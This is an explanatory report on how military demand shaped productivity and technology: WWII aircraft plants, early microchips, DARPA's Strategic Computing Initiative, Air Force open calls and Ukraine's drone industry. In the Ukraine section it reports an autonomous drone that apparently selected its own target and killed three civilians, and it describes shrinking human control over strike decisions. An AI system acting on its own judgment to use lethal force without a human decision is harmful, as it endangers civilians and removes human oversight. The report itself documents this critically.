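To separate cause from effect, Ilzetzki needed changes in orders that had nothing to do with how good a particular plant was. He found them in strategy. The services wanted more bombers after Pearl Harbor, more transport aircraft when the ground campaigns began, and more fighters in 1943, once it was clear that bombers needed escorts. For each production line, he therefore predicted demand from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. In simplified form, he estimated:

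change in productivity after h months = βₕ × predicted demand + allowances for the month, the production line and its recent output + error

When demand for a production line's aircraft rose by 1 percent, the line's output per hour rose by about a third of a percent within a year, and its total factor productivity rose by a similar amount. If the relationship held for much larger orders, doubling demand would cut the labour per aircraft by about a fifth. This is close to Wright's figure, but Ilzetzki measures demand by the current rate of production, whereas Wright's curve uses total output to date. These two measures moved together so closely during the war that Ilzetzki could not fully separate their effects.

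Ilzetzki's main finding is that productivity rose more at plants that were already busy. He measured how close each plant came to running at full strength around the clock. The typical plant reached 52 percent at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 percent in peacetime. After the same increase in demand, plants that began the war above the median gained 60 percent more output per hour than less busy plants did, and about twice as much TFP. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity", because a plant that has run out of space and workers has to find a better method to meet a new order, while a half-idle plant can add a shift.

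This may explain why aircraft makers cut the labour hours per plane even though, under cost-plus contracts, they had little to gain from cheaper planes. They had delivery schedules to meet and could not hire enough people, so cutting hours was one of the few ways left to make more planes.

According to newspapers and company reports, nearly half of all aircraft plants had adopted some mass-production method by the end of the war, and almost all of these had started out busy. Ilzetzki considers this evidence only suggestive. The median plant's share of work done by outside feeder plants rose from 10 to 30 percent, though some executives thought that subcontracting caused more trouble than it saved. The median plant was losing around 7 percent of its hours to absence by the end of 1943, with a peak of 9 percent that December. Companies responded with buses, childcare and prizes for attendance,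 and the rate fell back to 5 percent by 1945.

Ilzetzki's evidence that extra demand raised productivity is stronger than his evidence on why busy plants gained more, because the busy plants were not chosen at random. They were older, for example, though allowing for age did not weaken the result. Lower quality seems a smaller problem than it was for ships. Ilzetzki treated every redesign as a separate model, and in the few cases where a modification centre served a single plant, the centre did not need more staff as the plant became more productive. The aircraft industry was also ready to switch to mass production, as car makers had done decades before. The same pressure might have achieved much less in an industry that already used assembly lines.

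### Field's case against the production miracle

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, calculates that TFP across American manufacturing fell during the war despite these gains inside factories. He compares the growth of the sector's output with the growth of its labour and capital.

| Period | Change in manufacturing TFP per year |
|---|---|
| 1941–44 | −3.7 percent |
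| 1941–45 | −5.1 percent |
| 1941–48 | −1.4 percent |

Over the four years to 1945 this adds up to a fall of almost a fifth. Nearly half of the fall came in the last year, when the government cancelled orders and factories began to convert back to civilian work. The figures to 1944 are therefore a better guide to how well the war economy ran at its height, and they still show a loss of about a tenth. Productivity had partly recovered by 1948. An earlier article, *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth* (Field, 2008), looked at the whole private economy outside farming and found that TFP grew more slowly between 1941 and 1948 than before or after.

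Field, in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, gives two main reasons. The war forced companies to switch from products they knew how to make to unfamiliar ones, and it cut supplies of natural rubber and, on the East Coast, of oil. He also argues that little of the learning lasted, because most of it concerned particular products that the country stopped making around the time Japan surrendered. A car company, for example, had little use after the war for knowing how to assemble a B-24 quickly. Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, finds the argument persuasive, though surprising to anyone brought up on stories of production miracles.

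Ilzetzki and Field can both be right about the war years. Suppose 100 workers each make $10 worth of cars a day, and the government moves 60 of them to aircraft, where they at first make only $4 worth each. Average output falls from $10 to $6.40. If the aircraft workers double their output to $8 over the next two years, the average rises only to $8.80. Someone studying the aircraft plant would see productivity double, while someone studying the whole economy would see it fall by 12 percent from its level before the move.

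Ilzetzki's method also compares production lines with one another, so it leaves out anything that affected all of them in the same month, such as a general shortage of materials, and cannot show whether the country gained overall. Field's figures cover the whole sector, but they depend on how statisticians valued bombers and tanks, which had no civilian market and whose prices fell steeply. A different valuation could change the size of the decline, but only a very different one could turn a loss of a tenth into a gain.

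Thompson and Ilzetzki disagree more directly about capital. Thompson found that added equipment explained much of the apparent learning in shipyards, but Ilzetzki's result for aircraft barely changed when he allowed for investment in machinery. The industries may have differed. Aircraft plants added floor space and workers at about the same rate, whereas many shipyards were still installing basic equipment when they delivered their first ships.

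The disagreement over what lasted after 1945 is harder to settle. Ilzetzki found that among plants that had been busy early in the war, those with 10 percent more wartime output had about 1.3 percent more growth in patents over the following decade, relative to less busy plants. This suggests some lasting benefit, but patents are only a rough measure of productivity, and the detailed factory reports stopped with the war. Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential*, rejects the economist Robert Gordon's claim that mobilisation laid the foundations for post-war growth. Field's case is strong for the mass production of weapons but weaker for wartime research, since the skills radar engineers acquired were useful in civilian electronics for decades.

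The government wanted aircraft and ships by a certain date and was willing to waste labour to get them, so none of this makes the mobilisation a failure by the government's main standard. A mobilisation can deliver weapons years earlier while also making a country less productive.

### Who got the plants

When the fighting ended, the U.S. federal government owned more than $15 billion worth of war plants. The *Surplus Property Act of 1944* directed the government to use surplus property first to meet the needs of the war, then to help restore an economy of "free independent private enterprise" and encourage as many independent businesses as possible. These aims sometimes conflicted, because the company best able to use a plant was often the large one that already ran it.

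The prices buyers paid for war plants varied widely. Bethlehem Steel paid $22 million, the full construction cost, for the coke ovens, blast furnaces and other steelmaking facilities that the government had built on its property. Time noted that by many estimates some war plants were worth to a private buyer as little as a quarter of what they had cost, because wartime construction had been so expensive and the plants needed converting. Bethlehem probably paid the full price because the ovens and furnaces were part of its own works and nobody else could easily use them. In 1946 US Steel paid about a quarter of the construction cost for the government's large steelworks at Geneva, Utah.

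The DPC was eager to sell its plants before their uncertain future drove workers away. It offered to lease plants whole or in part and, according to Time, to lend buyers the entire purchase price. Sales still took years. By September 1947 the agency in charge of disposal had received industrial property valued at about $4.6 billion, nearly all of it from the DPC, and had sold about a third. For $350 million of these sales, the government kept a right to take the property back. The DPC's parent corporation had earlier sold another $500 million worth, some of it to tenants who used their options to buy.

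Owning the plants let the government decide who entered an industry after the war, which it could not have done by only placing orders. Before the war, Alcoa had been almost the only American producer of new aluminium, and it ran most of the aluminium plants that the government built during the war. After the war, the government sold or leased many of these plants to Reynolds and Kaiser, which gave Alcoa two substantial competitors. Ford chose not to buy the Willow Run plant it had run, and Kaiser-Frazer, a new car company, took it over.

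## Microchips and the Strategic Computing Initiative: the military as buyer and funder of computing

After the Second World War the United States kept paying companies for military technology in peacetime, and by the 1960s much of the money went into electronics. The Air Force and NASA, the civilian space agency, bought large numbers of integrated circuits, which companies had already invented but could sell to almost nobody else. These purchases helped the new chip industry get started. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the military, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme to create intelligent machines. It produced some useful technology but not the machines DARPA had promised.

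### The first customers for chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts several transistors and other components on one piece of silicon, so manufacturers don't have to wire them together separately. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built one in 1958, and the next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild devised a version that was easier to manufacture. Their companies paid for these inventions. The armed services had been funding other ways to shrink electronics, including stackable modules, thin films and an approach called "molecular electronics", but the industry settled on the silicon chip.

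Companies were also selling chips before the large government orders arrived. Chiappa (2015), in *Gov. & the machine(s) we love*, cites a history of the Apollo computer, according to which Fairchild was shipping chips commercially in 1961, a year before NASA approved them for its spacecraft. Private invention and public purchase weren't entirely separate, however, because the Air Force helped Texas Instruments develop its chips after Kilby's invention. In 1961 the company built the Air Force a demonstration computer in which 587 chips did the work of 8,500 transistors and other parts, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*.

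Civilian customers had little reason to buy the first microchips, which were slow, replaced only a handful of components each, and cost many times as much as the parts they replaced. But in a missile or spacecraft, every kilogram of electronics takes the place of fuel or payload, so a small component that used little power could be worth the price. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes an analyst, Slomovic, who credits two government decisions with moving chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA chose Fairchild's chips for the prototype of the Apollo guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose chips for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

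Texas Instruments won a contract in the autumn of 1962 to develop and produce 13 custom circuits for Minuteman II. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead designed the Apollo computer around one standard logic circuit, the NOR gate, whose output is on only when all its inputs are off. Engineers can build any logical operation from NOR gates, so MIT could order thousands of the same chip and compare suppliers on quality. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer of chips, according to the Computer History Museum.

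### How high prices paid for better manufacturing

The fullest yearly figures come from a passage copied into an online forum thread, *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, so they need some caution. The 1963 share matches the 1964 share and may be a copying error. The Fab's *The Pentagon's Chip* gives the same shares for 1962 and 1965 and adds one for 1972.

| Year | US government's share of chip purchases | Price of a basic Apollo chip |
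|---|---|---|
| 1962 | About 100 percent | No figure |
| 1963 | 85 percent (doubtful) | $15 |
| 1964 | 85 percent | No figure |
| 1965 | 72 percent | No figure |
| 1969 | No figure | $1.58 |
| 1972 | 42 percent | No figure |

The price of a chip fell by about 31 percent a year from 1963 to 1969, and the later chips did more and were more reliable. This decline is more informative than one measured from MIT's first order, at $1,000 a chip, because a small first order of a new component is close to buying samples.

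Prices could fall this fast because early manufacturers threw away much of what they made. They produce many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, and a speck of dust or a small error can ruin a chip. The cost of each good chip is roughly:

cost per working chip = cost of processing a wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × share that work)

Suppose a wafer costs $200 to process and holds 200 chips. If 5 percent of them work, each good chip costs $20. If 40 percent work, each costs $2.50. To raise the share that works, engineers have to run the production line, find out why chips fail and change the process. A company cannot do this for long if nobody will buy the first chips at $20 each.

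The Air Force and NASA were willing to pay high prices for early microchips. According to The Fab, a Minuteman circuit that stored one bit of information cost about $55 in 1962. That price kept production lines running while most of the output was still poor. MIT also sent faulty lots back, so suppliers had to improve their manufacturing to keep the business, and the government did not have to tell them how.

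The volume of purchases in 1965 was 20 times that of 1962. If this figure and the shares in the table both count chips across the whole market, civilian customers bought more than five times as many chips in 1965 as the entire industry had sold in 1962. Competition for these customers gave companies another reason to cut prices, so, as with the Liberty ships, large government orders were not the only cause of the fall.

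Nobody has a firm estimate of how much earlier cheap chips arrived because of these orders. Without them, companies would have had to find civilian buyers willing to pay several times the price of ordinary transistors, or sell at a loss until costs came down. Some would probably have managed it, since they were already selling chips in 1961. A delay of a few years seems more likely than one of decades, and it would mainly have affected mass production, because the discovery and the first working chips came before the orders.

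The government gained little lasting control over the technology. As the main customer, it could set reliability standards and decide which firms got the largest orders, but it did not own the factories. By 1972 most sales were to other customers, and companies could plan new chips for calculators and office computers.

### A pyramid of technologies

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had much longer-term aims. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put its cost at just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, on top of what the agency already spent on computing. DARPA commissioned their history, but quarrelled with them over who would control the findings and withdrew its support before they had finished. They never got full access to the agency's records, but they interviewed many of the people involved and collected documents from former staff.

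The idea for the Strategic Computing Initiative came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped build the forerunner of the internet. He thought that chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for large advances, and that together they could produce intelligent machines. The timing was good because President Reagan was raising defence spending and Japan had announced its Fifth Generation programme, which seemed to threaten the American lead in computing.

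Kahn drew the programme as a pyramid, in which each layer would supply the one above. In the published plan of October 1983 the layers were, from the bottom:

- *Infrastructure*, such as networks, research computers and a service that made chips from researchers' own designs.
- *Microelectronics*, meaning faster and tougher chips.
- *Computer architecture*, especially machines in which many processors work on a problem at the same time.
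- *Artificial intelligence*, divided into vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. An expert system applies a large set of if-then rules that programmers have drawn from human specialists.
- *Military applications*, one for each of the three main services.

Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, disagreed about which end of the pyramid should drive the work. Kahn wanted to strengthen the lower layers and see what they made possible. Cooper wanted to start with machines the military could use and let their requirements guide the research. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that Kahn thought it somewhat futile to name applications in advance. Cooper also knew the work was uncertain, but he believed that Congress would fund only something it could picture.

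Cooper largely won. The 1983 plan combined Kahn's pyramid with timelines running to 1993 and proposed spending about $600 million in the first phase. It did not explain how application managers could design machines around components that nobody had invented. They would miss their dates if they waited for the research, but if they used existing parts, the applications would no longer drive the research.

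### The vehicle, the pilot's assistant and the naval planner

The army's application was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robot scout. It was meant to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its own route, avoid obstacles, observe a target and report back. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need between 10 billion and 100 billion instructions per second, while the computers of 1983 executed 30 to 40 million. The vehicle therefore needed a computer at least 250 times faster, and possibly more than 3,000 times faster, that would fit inside it and use less than a kilowatt.

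Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle programme, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule was realistic, then added about 20 percent to their numbers. They objected, and he settled for something in between. In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. The university and company researchers who were to supply better vision software got their contracts later. MIT got its only in August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first public demonstration.

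In that demonstration the vehicle followed a paved road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometres an hour, a slow walking pace. DARPA claimed that this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. Martin Marietta had bought most of the components off the shelf because it had no time to try anything experimental. That November the vehicle passed a harder test that required it to take a sharp curve and turn around.

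Road-following was much harder than expected. The vision system behaved differently from one day to the next as the light changed. Shadows, dirt tracked onto the road by heavy vehicles, and patches of new asphalt confused it. The University of Maryland wrote one program that worked on flat ground and another that worked on hills but not on curves. A third handled both hills and curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

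The demonstrations made this worse because each had a fixed date and course, so Martin Marietta wrote software for that course rather than for driving in general. One obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, and its makers could not test it in a car park. The engineers were also so busy preparing for the next demonstration that other researchers could seldom use the vehicle to test their own ideas, which had been one of the main reasons for building it. DARPA eventually cancelled the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon University continued a smaller project with its own robot vans, which by 2002 could do far more than any autonomous vehicle of 1983, but still not what the plan had called for.

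For the Air Force, DARPA planned a Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems that would monitor the aircraft's condition, help with navigation and suggest tactics. It had to understand speech in a noisy cockpit and answer at once, because advice a minute late would be useless in combat. The project produced some useful components before DARPA cancelled it too.

The navy's battle management programme did better. Developers set up a test room beside the operations centre at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the commanders received. Experienced officers tried the software and told the developers what was wrong with it. One expert system tracked the readiness of ships and helped to assign them, and another compared American and enemy forces. The navy found both useful for planning and analysis. It had set the requirements itself, and the task also suited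 the technology, since a planning program receives its facts as data and doesn't have to recognise a road in poor light.

### Why the programme fell short

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "failed for want of connection". The vehicle needed vision software, the software needed faster computers, and the managers of each layer had to plan around advances in the others that might not come. If, for example, each of four layers has an independent 70 percent chance of delivering on time, the probability that all four do so is only 0.7⁴, or 24 percent.

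Frequent changes in staff and management added to the difficulty. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway all left DARPA within months of each other in 1985. Conway was the computer scientist who had turned Kahn's ideas into the published plan. The historians count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long. The official who was trying to reunite the research with the applications then had to spend much of their time dealing with budget cuts in 1986 and 1987.

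Better management would have helped but probably would not have produced the robot scout. Computers became much faster during the programme, as planned, but expert systems and vision were the greatest disappointments. Researchers could write an expert system for one job but could not build a general one for programmers to adapt to any job. Nobody found a vision method that worked reliably outdoors. A timetable could do little to fill these gaps in basic knowledge, which were much like the missing physics in the 1932 bomb project that Levin and Maas imagine.

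The budget of a billion dollars over ten years was not what limited the vision researchers most, and speech research in the same programme met its targets. A larger budget might still have paid for several competing vehicles instead of one main contractor, which would have tested more ideas.

### What it delivered, and the claim that its value came later

Speech recognition and natural language programs met or exceeded their 1983 goals, and some entered military and commercial use. The chip-making service let students and university researchers send in a design electronically and get back a working chip in weeks. DARPA kept paying for it because no company could run it at a profit.

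The most visible success was in parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors. DARPA backed Intel and a start-up called Thinking Machines, and bought their machines for its researchers when much of the industry doubted the design had a future. The machines worked, but programmers found them very hard to use for most tasks. By 1993 the two companies held about two-thirds of the market for the largest parallel computers, which critics attributed to DARPA's favour. A congressional audit that year found that the agency had stressed hardware while the software was still too primitive to make use of it. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. DARPA's support had given the firm a market, but may also have sheltered it for too long from the demands of ordinary customers.

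Most of the programme's veterans told the historians that it had made a historic contribution to computing. They wanted a history of the technology and resisted questions about people and politics. Their best example of that contribution is DART, a program for planning troop and supply movements. Some people say its use in the 1991 Gulf War justified everything DARPA spent on AI during the initiative. This may be true, but nobody has published accounts that would let an outsider check it, and even a large saving in military transport would not show that AI as a whole advanced any sooner.

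The veterans also argue more broadly that research of this kind takes decades to produce results. Roland and Shiman partly accept this, and wrote in 2002 that it was too soon to judge many of the results. Later events support the veterans on one point, because developers now train AI models on very large numbers of processors working in parallel. But those processors descend mainly from graphics chips for video games, not from the machines DARPA bought. Today's models also learn from data, whereas the expert systems at the centre of the 1983 plan relied on rules that people wrote by hand. The initiative trained researchers and kept some fields going, so it probably brought parts of AI forward, most likely speech recognition, though the evidence doesn't show by how many years.

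In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen notes that while DARPA spent huge sums on AI, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding. He wonders what would have happened if the programme had supported networking instead. The contrast is a little unfair, because the web ran on an internet that DARPA and other public agencies had paid for earlier, but it does show how easily a plan can leave out the field about to matter most. DARPA kept networking outside the initiative until the late 1980s, although Kahn had made his name in networking.

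In the 1980s, a group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility protested that the programme would lead to autonomous weapons. The programme never came close to producing them, and by the early 1990s DARPA had quietly dropped machine intelligence as a goal and moved its effort to high-performance computing for science.

### Buying a product and ordering a breakthrough

Chips were a young technology when the Air Force and NASA ordered them. The agencies knew that chips worked, but they took a risk on whether manufacturers could make enough reliable ones in time. Money, repeated orders and strict testing can solve that kind of problem. The agencies could also tell quickly whether a supplier was improving, by counting the faulty chips in each delivery.

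DARPA, by contrast, set dates for machines that depended on discoveries nobody had made. A buyer could check whether a batch of chips met the specification, but a demonstration was a poor test of progress towards these machines, because a contractor could pass it with software that would never work anywhere else.

Two cases cannot prove a rule, and the atomic bomb is an obvious exception. The army ordered a weapon that nobody had built, and got it. But the army could choose among several known routes to a bomb, while computer scientists in 1983 had no comparable list of methods for making a machine see.

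Large purchases speed up only technology that already exists, so an order for chips in 1955 would have achieved nothing. They also help the civilian market only if civilian buyers want similar products. Civilian computer makers wanted small, reliable chips once the price fell, but there was little demand for B-24 bombers after 1945.

### Open calls at the US Air Force

Neither case shows how closely a government should specify what it wants, since the Minuteman circuits succeeded under very strict specifications. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) has better evidence, from an Air Force programme that pays small companies for early research. In its usual "conventional" calls, the Air Force describes a particular technology, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added "open" calls, in which a company could propose anything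 it thought the Air Force might need. The two kinds of call then ran side by side with the same review process.

Simply comparing winners with losers would mislead, because better companies are more likely to win. The researchers therefore compared companies just above and just below the cutoff for an award. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget decided how many could win, so nobody could easily push a favourite over the line. Two companies close to the cutoff should be much alike except that one got the money. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

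outcome = β₁ × won an award + β₂ × won an open award + allowances for the company's rank and the particular competition + error

Winning a conventional award had an estimated effect of −8.6 percentage points on a company's chance of later getting a Defense Department contract outside the small-business programme, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect of winning an open award was 20.0 points higher, so an open award raised that chance by 11.4 points. The main sample covers 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before, and the researchers followed them into early 2023.

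| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | No effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Patent of above-median originality | +7 points | No positive effect |
| Further awards from the small-business programme | No effect | Higher chance, though the estimate is imprecise |

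The last row matters to the Air Force because some companies rely on a series of small research awards and never supply anything the military uses. Open awards did better even though they were smaller, providing about $50,000 over three months, compared with $150,000 over nine months for the other awards.

Open calls also drew in different companies, which were more often based in places like Silicon Valley and less likely to have sold to the military before, but this explains at most part of the difference in results between open and conventional awards. When Howell and colleagues controlled for each company's age, size and type of technology, the results barely changed. Within the conventional programme, awards increased patenting more when the call was less specific. And among 507 companies that had first applied to a conventional call and later to an open one, winning the open award still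 raised the chance of a further defence contract by 15.1 percentage points.

The researchers suggest that open calls work because companies know about uses for their technology that the military has not thought of. A winner can also show investors that a very large customer is interested. One early winner, the weapons start-up Anduril, received its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in defence contracts by the end of 2023.

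The direction of these results is more certain than their size, because the margins of error are wide. One of the researchers works for the Air Force, and another held an unpaid government post to do the study, though the method leaves little room for biased scoring. The measures also somewhat favour the open calls, because venture capital and patents reflect commercial promise. A conventional project to replace silver paint might succeed completely without leading to either. Later defence contracts are a fairer test, but the researchers could not check whether each contract was for the technology the award had funded.

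The study's findings apply most to technology that companies are already developing for civilian customers and could adapt for the military. They apply much less to a missile guidance system, whose parts must fit together and which has only one buyer. The awards were also far too small to test how an open call would have worked for a programme on the scale of Strategic Computing. Congress nevertheless found the early results persuasive enough that in 2022 it required every part of the Defense Department that runs such a small-business programme to hold at least one open call a year.

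## Ukraine: drones and battlefield AI since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has run something close to the US Air Force's open calls on a national scale, letting companies, many of them new to weapons, offer the army whatever they think it can use. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, for example, used to sell treat-dispensing pet cameras. His companies now make drones that fly the last part of the way to a target by themselves. Dozens of Ukrainian units use these drones, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

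Ukraine turned to drones largely because it was short of artillery shells, aircraft and soldiers. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers while watching live video from its camera through a headset. Just Security puts the price at $300 to $400. *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, estimates that by 2025 drones caused 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties.

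### How the army buys drones

Volunteers and small workshops, rather than the state, organised the first wave of drone production. Ukraine's drone units were badly underfunded, so volunteers raised money from the public, and the workshops, some in people's homes, built drones to suit particular units. Because the workshops were scattered, they were hard for Russia to bomb.

On 26 April 2023 the government launched Brave1, a body that gives grants to weapons developers and connects them with the armed forces. Ukraine's Ministry of Economy (2023) names four ministries, the General Staff and the National Security and Defence Council as its founders. Registered developers get easier access to public procurement and to direct orders from military units, as InVenture explains, and a grant can reach 8 million hryvnias, or about $190,000. By the end of 2025 Brave1 had awarded more than 2.6 billion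 hryvnias and registered nearly 4,900 products, according to ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025). State auditors found that the grants had accelerated development. However, Mykhailo Fedorov, whose digital ministry helped set up Brave1, announced the finding, so it is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation would be.

Government orders mattered far more than grants. In 2024 alone the government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones worth 114 billion hryvnias, more than 40 times the total Brave1 had awarded in grants by the end of 2025. Military orders for radar had also been far larger than its research budget.

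The rules for these purchases have changed several times. In December 2024 the government began to require certificates and expert assessments for each model because the quality of the workshops' products was uneven. OSW found that this slowed deliveries and gave officials new opportunities for corruption. In June 2025 the defence ministry opened DOT-Chain Defence, an online system that lets brigades in important sectors order FPV drones directly from approved makers, though only about a dozen could take part at first. Under another scheme, ePoints, units earn points for hits confirmed on video and can spend them on equipment. A unit can therefore stop ordering a drone that works badly without waiting for central approval.

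Makers also hear directly from their users. The American company Skydio sent drones that were easy to jam because their radio frequencies were fixed, and the drones gained a poor reputation among Ukrainian troops. Its staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a new model. This account comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies report based on dozens of interviews. The OSRD had to send scientists overseas to collect such complaints, whereas many Ukrainian engineers work within a day's drive of the front.

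### Output, makers and design changes

| Year | Drones of all types | FPV drones | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No figure | 3,000–5,000 | Outside estimate |
| 2023 | 800,000, or 415,000 on a lower count | No figure | Press reports |
| 2024 | 1.7 to 2.2 million | More than 1.5 million | Officials and outside institutes |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 3 million | Government |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | No figure | Government |

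The higher drone counts come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) and the lower ones from Interfax-Ukraine. Independent analysts agree with the government on roughly 4 million for 2025, but TechRadar reports they expect only 5 or 6 million in 2026. Officials also say Ukraine has the capacity to make more than 8 million FPV drones a year.

Estimates of the industry's growth depend on which companies are counted. Army Recognition (2025) reports that the number of drone manufacturers grew from roughly ten before the war to several hundred. OSW counted 41 new aerospace companies in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, probably nearly all of them drone firms. For defence technology as a whole, the Snake Island Institute (2026) reports about a dozen companies in 2022 and around 1,500 in 2025.

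CUAS Hub reports that drone designs change every six weeks, and an analyst quoted by Army Technology says new countermeasures can make even the best model useless within a few weeks. Some software changes faster. When a new type of Russian drone appears, the makers of Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for aircraft, need about a week to collect enough recordings to train their program to recognise it.

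Ukraine's drone design cycles are short partly because the products fail so quickly. A new radio that gets past Russian jamming may only restore the performance the old one had two months earlier. Small workshops adapt to design changes more easily than Willow Run did with the B-24, because they assemble bought parts by hand and have few expensive tools to replace.

### What AI does

Most of the AI in these drones is image recognition. Developers train a program on many labelled pictures of tanks, guns and people until it can find similar objects in new video. On a drone, the program marks possible targets for the pilot, who may be tired or watching a poor video feed.

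Similar software can steer the drone in the last stretch of flight. Jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, and by some estimates it stopped up to 75 percent of the drones both sides used in 2024. With AI guidance, the pilot chooses a target while the link still works, and the drone then follows it without further help. On Azhnyuk's drone, the software takes over for the last 500 metres.

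Delta, the defence ministry's battlefield information system, combines tens of terabytes of data a day from drones, satellites, microphones and intercepted Russian messages. It puts the results on a digital map that commanders and many ordinary soldiers can open on a phone or tablet. Zvook's detections typically reach the map within 12 seconds, and 1.6 percent of them are false alarms. Another program, Griselda, transcribes intercepted conversations and picks out names and places. Its founder estimates that it replaces 99 percent of the human labour, but no independent source has confirmed this.

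AI also sorts Delta's drone video, which amounts to more than 100,000 streams a month. It detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry doesn't give a false-alarm rate, and without one the figure means little, since a program could score higher by marking every object as a target. When CSIS described the system in 2025, people still did most of the classifying and recording of what the videos showed.

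### How widely Ukraine uses it, and how well it works

In 2024 the Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones the country made that year. According to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), Ukraine used more than 10,000 AI-guided drones of a single type, the Hornet, in three months of 2026. The ministry wants AI on every front-line drone but evidently has not achieved this yet.

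The best-known estimate of effectiveness, from CSIS, is that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, is a former adviser to Kyiv (Breaking Defense, 2025), and she based the figures on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers rather than a controlled test. A strike counts as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, rather than at a chosen point on it.

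The starting figure is open to dispute. In 2024 a Ukrainian official put the hit rate of manually flown drones at 30 to 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. If 15 percent of manual drones succeed, a unit needs an average of 6.7 (1 ÷ 0.15) for each success, compared with 1.3 AI-guided drones at a success rate of 75 percent, so AI reduces the number needed by four-fifths. If 40 percent of manual drones succeed, the unit needs 2.5, and AI still reduces the number by about half. Commanders may also have given the new drones to their best crews, which would make the software look better than it is.

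In October 2025, OSW estimated that 60 to 80 percent of FPV drone strikes still failed to destroy their targets, because of armour as well as jamming. It judged that AI guidance needed more development before wide use, since poor video confused the software, which also could not reliably aim at a tank's weak spots.

### What people still decide

In most Ukrainian systems a person still decides whether to fire, according to an arms makers' association cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Рои дронов и "умная" навигация*. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard programmer calls the present stage "task-level autonomy", meaning that software handles single jobs such as tracking or the final approach.

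Human control over drones is shrinking. The defence ministry describes a common use in which a commander assigns a drone to an area, and the drone finds a target there and acts according to its mission. A person may not have chosen the target. Even when a pilot has picked it, nobody can call the drone off once jamming has cut the link.

In July 2026 a Russian drone with no radio antenna killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had chosen the target itself, according to a New York Times report described in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*.

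### Who may train on the battlefield data

Image recognition needs labelled examples, and Ukraine has an unusual supply of them. By 2024 it had about 2 million hours of drone video, according to Forces News. Avengers, a volunteer team that later joined the Delta project, began labelling footage from roadside cameras in 2022 and then moved on to drone video. Volunteers and private companies helped because the ministry did not have enough staff. The collection has 5 million labelled frames, more than any private company could easily gather.

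Ukrainian companies can train models on this collection through a platform called Avengers Labs. They must sign a licence with the ministry and have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there and no sanctions against them. A cabinet resolution of March 2026 sets the terms. A separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, runs on software from the American company Palantir. It focused at first on images of attack drones, to help interceptors find them. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* notes that the public announcements don't specify the platform's data rights or commercial terms.

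Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026 and had left the post by August, called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in dealings with allies. In March he offered them access. Britain was the first foreign government to gain access to Avengers Labs, under an agreement signed on 24 August. In return, it promised help from its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Britain had also just cleared the missile maker MBDA to release classified information so that Ukraine could assemble SCALP missiles. DroneXL (2026) treats this clearance as part of the exchange.

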